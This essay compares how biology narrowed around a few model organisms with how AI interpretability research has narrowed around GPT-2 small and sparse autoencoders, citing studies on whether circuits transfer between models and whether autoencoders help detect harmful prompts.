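Biologists choose laboratory animals partly because they develop quickly and reliably. The developmental biologist Jessica Bolker argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) that this makes the sample of species biased as well as small. Choosing this way favours animals with "highly canalized" development, which takes nearly the same course despite differences in genes or surroundings. The worm *C. elegans* is an extreme case, because its cells divide in almost the same pattern in every animal. A biologist who studied only such species could easily conclude that surroundings matter little to development in general. Adding more species wouldn't correct the bias if biologists chose them for the same reasons.

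Breeding for the laboratory removes still more variation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Developmental Biology* notes that manipulation might also make an organism more representative, a possibility critics have largely overlooked. For example, worm researchers now engineer strains with mutations that model human diseases.

The problem matters most when people want to apply the results. Bolker, interviewed in *Perfect model* (Varshney, 2012), gives the example of Parkinson's disease. Researchers often judge treatments by how well rats move, but patients may also suffer a decline in thinking that the rats don't clearly show. A treatment could improve the rats' movement without helping with that decline. Gallant (2025) reports in *Biologists should embrace Earth’s biodiversity as a library of solutions* that nearly 80 per cent of treatments that succeed in mice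 fail in human trials, often because the two species' bodies work differently. Poorly designed mouse experiments may account for some of those failures.

### Fewer papers on other insects

Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, measured how research on nervous systems and behaviour narrowed. In 1997 US researchers published 53 papers in this area on *Drosophila* and 28 on all other insects. In 2017 they published 106 on *Drosophila* and 16 on other insects, which raised the fly's share of the insect papers from 65 to 87 per cent.

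Most of that rise came from growth in fly research. If papers on other insects had stayed at 28, the fly's share would still have reached 79 per cent. But the number of papers on other insects fell, and the decline over the whole period from 1990 was statistically significant. The number of papers on fish other than the zebrafish also fell.

Farris found that the shift in papers began before US funding agencies changed what they supported. She concludes that researchers started the shift, attracted by new methods for altering genes in flies, worms, mice and zebrafish, and that funders then reinforced it. Between 1997 and 2017, neuroscience and behaviour grants from the US National Science Foundation fell from 200 to 70, and most of the decline was in grants for work on species without these genetic tools.

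Better tools can't fully explain the decline in work on other organisms, because researchers abroad could use them too. Farris found no significant fall in papers on other insects or other fish outside the United States, though papers on rats, chicks and clawed frogs declined both there and in the United States. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* found that a few groups of species already received most of the attention in 1965, decades before "model organism" became an official label.

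Farris quotes Bolker's comparison of standard organisms to a high-magnification lens, which shows more detail over a smaller area. Gallant gives an example of what a field might miss outside that area. Diabetes researchers studied the Gila monster, a venomous lizard, because its blood sugar stays stable through long fasts. They found exendin-4, which doctors now use to treat type 2 diabetes. Researchers who studied only mice would have had little reason to look for it.

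### How cancer researchers came to share one approach

Cancer research in the 1980s narrowed around a theory and a set of methods instead of a species. For *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura (1988) interviewed and observed researchers as they turned to oncogenes, genes that can make a normal cell cancerous. She attributes the speed of the change to a "package" that combined the theory that changes in these genes lie behind many different cancers with new techniques for copying, altering and reading DNA, which let people test the theory.

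The techniques were difficult at first, but by the early 1980s companies sold the materials by post, manuals gave step-by-step recipes, and machines were taking over work that had once earned students their doctorates. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes, pieces of DNA used to detect oncogenes, that a technician spent all day making and sending them. It eventually gave its stocks to the American Type Culture Collection, the repository that Furman and Stern later studied. Newcomers learned from the theory which genes to examine and how to interpret the results.

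Together, the theory and techniques gave people what Fujimura calls "doable" problems, which a laboratory can solve with the money, skills and time it has, and whose results other people will value. One researcher described his work as a series of obvious steps: identify a protein, copy its gene, then read the gene's sequence. A student who switched from immunology remembered his professor saying, "There's the funding, go for it." Young scientists needed quick results to win grants and jobs, and oncogene research provided them. Fujimura argues that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had.

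NIH listed 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in funding in 1983, and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of the increase may be older work under a new label, because NIH created the category only in 1983. Funding for other approaches fell as oncogene funding grew. In 1983, the director of the National Cancer Institute said the institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30 per cent in six years, which he justified on scientific grounds.

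Fujimura explains how researchers came to agree on an approach, but she doesn't estimate what the neglected approaches would have found. The agreement may have been a good bet, since at least one oncogene, BCL2, led to a successful treatment. Studies of the worm helped researchers understand how the gene works.

### Worm genes with human counterparts

Researchers first identified BCL2 at a chromosome break in human lymphoma cells. According to *PD-1*, an Australian group then discovered that the gene keeps cells alive rather than making them multiply. This unexpectedly linked BCL2 to the cell-death genes that Robert Horvitz's laboratory was studying in the worm. One of these, *ced-9*, prevents cells from dying. In 1992 researchers showed that *ced-9* and BCL2 are similar in structure and function, and *Regulation of Developmental Cell Death in the Animal Kingdom* calls them functionally interchangeable.

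Worm researchers were not the first to discover BCL2 or its effect, but they had found other genes in the same process that also turned out to have human counterparts. The match between worm and human genes linked a human cancer gene to a pathway that people could study by breeding worms. Ambros and colleagues report that drugs blocking the BCL2 family of proteins, such as venetoclax, are effective against certain blood cancers.

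The details carry over less well than the general role. *Human exceptional longevity* warns that part of the worm protein behaves differently from its mammalian relatives, which matters for testing drugs on worms. Even in worms, Tucker, Reddien and colleagues (2024), in *The pro-apoptotic function of the C. elegans BCL-2 homolog CED-9*, found that the *ced-9* protein still prevented cell death when they disrupted its attachment to another protein, CED-4. Biologists had thought that the protection depended on this attachment. The disruption instead weakened the protein's less familiar ability to promote cell death.

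MicroRNAs show how hard it can be to tell from one species whether a finding applies to others. When researchers reported the first of these very short RNAs, *lin-4*, in the worm in 1993, they knew of no obvious counterpart in other species. For about six years it might have been peculiar to the worm, and more experiments on *lin-4* in worms, however good, could not have settled the question. Gary Ruvkun's laboratory then found a second microRNA, *let-7*, and looked for it in other species. According to Harvard Medical School, humans, fruit flies, zebrafish and sea urchins all have identical versions. Scientific American puts the number of human microRNA genes at more than 1,000.

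BCL2 and *let-7* are famous because they match between worms and humans, so they make worm genes in general seem more like human genes than they are. Ambros and colleagues say that nearly 40 per cent of worm genes have human counterparts with clearly similar sequences. Many others do the same job as a human gene with a less obviously similar sequence, but a worm gene picked at random may well have no human equivalent.

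### Does GPT-2 small resemble other models?

Interpretability researchers can't appeal to common descent, so they have to check directly whether a finding about one model holds for others. The best-studied example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the two-name task. It consists of attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that reaches a score of 0.9 on its measure of this task. GPT-2 small needs three, and its best pair scores only 0.466. Researchers at Stanford had trained five other models of the same size and design, each from a different random start. In each of these, a pair of heads scores above 0.9. The model that interpretability researchers have studied most is therefore the exception among the six. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since the five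 Stanford models agree despite their different starts. But they also share a training recipe and a small change to how attention works, and either could explain the difference.

A method tested only on GPT-2 small can seem to work fairly well but fail on larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested the same task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. In all six models, it found a set of directions in the activations that control the answer. Changing the activations along those directions made the model choose the wrong name. A simpler method uses only one direction, the difference between the average activations for the two answers. On a scale from 1 (the answer stays the same) to 0 (it reverses completely), this method scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small but more than 0.94 in the other five models, which means it had little effect on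 their answers.

Other research measures how much circuits overlap. The measure is the number of connections that two circuits have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports these overlaps:

| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | Pronoun puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
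| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 7B and Llama 70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 55 of them at an overlap of 0.38 and about 90 at 0.82. Circuits match best for arithmetic and between models from the same family. The exact numbers are tentative because they depend on the study's rule for matching features between models, which was to pair features that tend to be active together.

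A low overlap between two models' circuits doesn't necessarily mean that the models work differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits within a single model, using differently worded or more complex versions of the same task. Average overlaps ranged from only 0.30 to 0.66. In one of the worst cases, a circuit found for one version of a task reproduced 39 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's behaviour on a second version, while the second version's own circuit reproduced 93 per cent. A researcher who changes both the model and the sentences can't tell which change made a circuit fail.

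As with *ced-9*, broad findings seem to carry over better than details. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that the structure of computer code shows up in early layers of a DeepSeek model and late layers of a Qwen model. Ranking concepts by how much programming languages share them gave a similar order in both models, but the amount of sharing differed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly found that copies of a model with different random starts passed the same milestones in training, and that other models passed them too, at slightly different times. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a new model to contain something like a known mechanism, but not to expect it in the same layer.

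### When the tools suggest the question

Researchers often have practical reasons for returning to GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains the choice of the two-name task: the answer is one word, success is easy to score, the sentences are easy to vary, and earlier work allows comparison. These reasons are sensible for any one study and close to Fujimura's description of a doable problem, but if most researchers follow them, harder tasks get less attention. Barez and colleagues say that it remains difficult to explain behaviour that develops over many words, which includes most of what people use chatbots for.

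Sparse autoencoders came with a package of theory and methods much like the one for oncogenes. The theory was that the features they learned would match the model's own concepts. Free libraries and published feature collections supplied the methods. A researcher could adjust the training formula, show that it gave more accurate descriptions with the same number of features, and publish the result without showing that the features were useful for anything.

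In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had made Gemma Scope, tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 chat model. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including some that disguised the request in unfamiliar ways. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on these new prompts. An ordinary probe uses all the activations and might learn accidental details of the training prompts, while a detector that uses a few meaningful features should ignore them.

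The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations also did worse, so the autoencoders had probably discarded some relevant information.

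The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. The team had used autoencoder features to discover that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and had removed these differences. Otherwise the ordinary probes might have learned to detect brackets.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders did better than simple probes on some datasets, but simple probes did better on average in every setting. Adding autoencoders to a combination of other methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with. Earlier successes had mostly come from single examples, and not all included a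 careful comparison.

Smith and colleagues decided to give less priority to basic research on autoencoders because of their own results and those of several other groups, including failures to steer models and make them forget information. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in the method.

### The case for continuing

Even these critics give reasons to keep working on autoencoders. A probe needs labelled examples of what researchers are already looking for, whereas an autoencoder can find patterns that nobody thought to label. Tests of detection therefore favour probes. This is a good argument, but Kantamneni and Engels found that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns in datasets.

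The model may also have no single concept of "harmful intent", in which case the autoencoder may have described the activations correctly. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that the method would still be wrong for the job. They also think some of its flaws can be fixed, and mention a newer design that made substantial progress on two of them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise says a future version might be useful even if current ones aren't.

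More recent evidence suggests that the flaws are serious. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. This can happen because different sets of directions can describe the same data. You can give any location in a city as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, but only one of these pairs may match the streets. Much of the earlier research had measured progress by the accuracy of reconstructions, which doesn't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

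Google DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who led the Gemma Scope 2 paper, had also worked on the comparison with probes. The release is consistent with the team's earlier decision to keep autoencoders as a tool while doing less research on improving them. But it may encourage other people to stay with the method, because anyone can now use its trained components for free, while someone with a rival idea has to pay to train their own.

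So far, interpretability researchers seem to be diversifying their methods anyway. In 2026, AuditBench reported that autoencoders gave an automated investigator little help, which added to existing doubts about them, and many of Neuronpedia's additions that year were for other methods. Autoencoders still look useful for exploring a model or finding problems in a dataset. But there is little evidence that they beat a simple probe when researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples.

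### What could reduce the risk

Using several common systems helps only if they differ in the ways that matter. Suppose a finding holds in half of all models. The chance that it holds in three unrelated models is one in eight. If the three are so similar that they always agree, the chance is one in two, and testing the second and third adds nothing. Language researchers tend to use several open models, but most of these are transformers of similar size, so Bolker's worry about species that biologists chose for the same reasons applies here too.

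AI researchers can test a result on a second system much more easily than biologists, who may need new animals and years of practice. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) is a good example of how to design such a test. It first studied how models respond when researchers alter some of their components, using one type of task, four models of similar size and components selected for the study. It then tested GPT-2 small, which is about a hundred times smaller, on the two-name task, using attention heads that others had already published, so none of these could have been picked to suit the result. GPT-2 small may be more useful as a second test than as the only model in a study. A failed test is also worth publishing because, as Bolker says of animals, disagreement between models shows how far researchers can generalise from them.

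Shared benchmarks with known answers can expose a bad method sooner, as the artificial activations did for autoencoders. But a method may do well on artificial data and fail on a real model, and a published answer may stop being a fair test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, GPT-5 was asked about the two-name circuit and named the main groups of heads, with positions for some of them, without running an experiment. Benchmark makers could keep some answers private or regularly create new models with different faults. Regular changes would also make it harder for everyone to tune their methods to the same few cases, which is another kind of narrowing.

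Funders can also pay for tools that work on many systems. Gallant recommends this for biology, along with grants for research on unusual species and reviewers who know those species. He cites JBrowse, a genome viewer, as one of the tools that already serve hundreds of research communities. It descends from a program that WormBase developed, so work done for the worm now helps researchers who study other species. TransformerLens and nnsight similarly work with many families of models. Sharing doesn't always narrow a field, since wider access also brought new questions to research on engineered mice. Published feature collections are more likely to narrow one, because each fits a single model and nobody can yet reliably translate its features to another.
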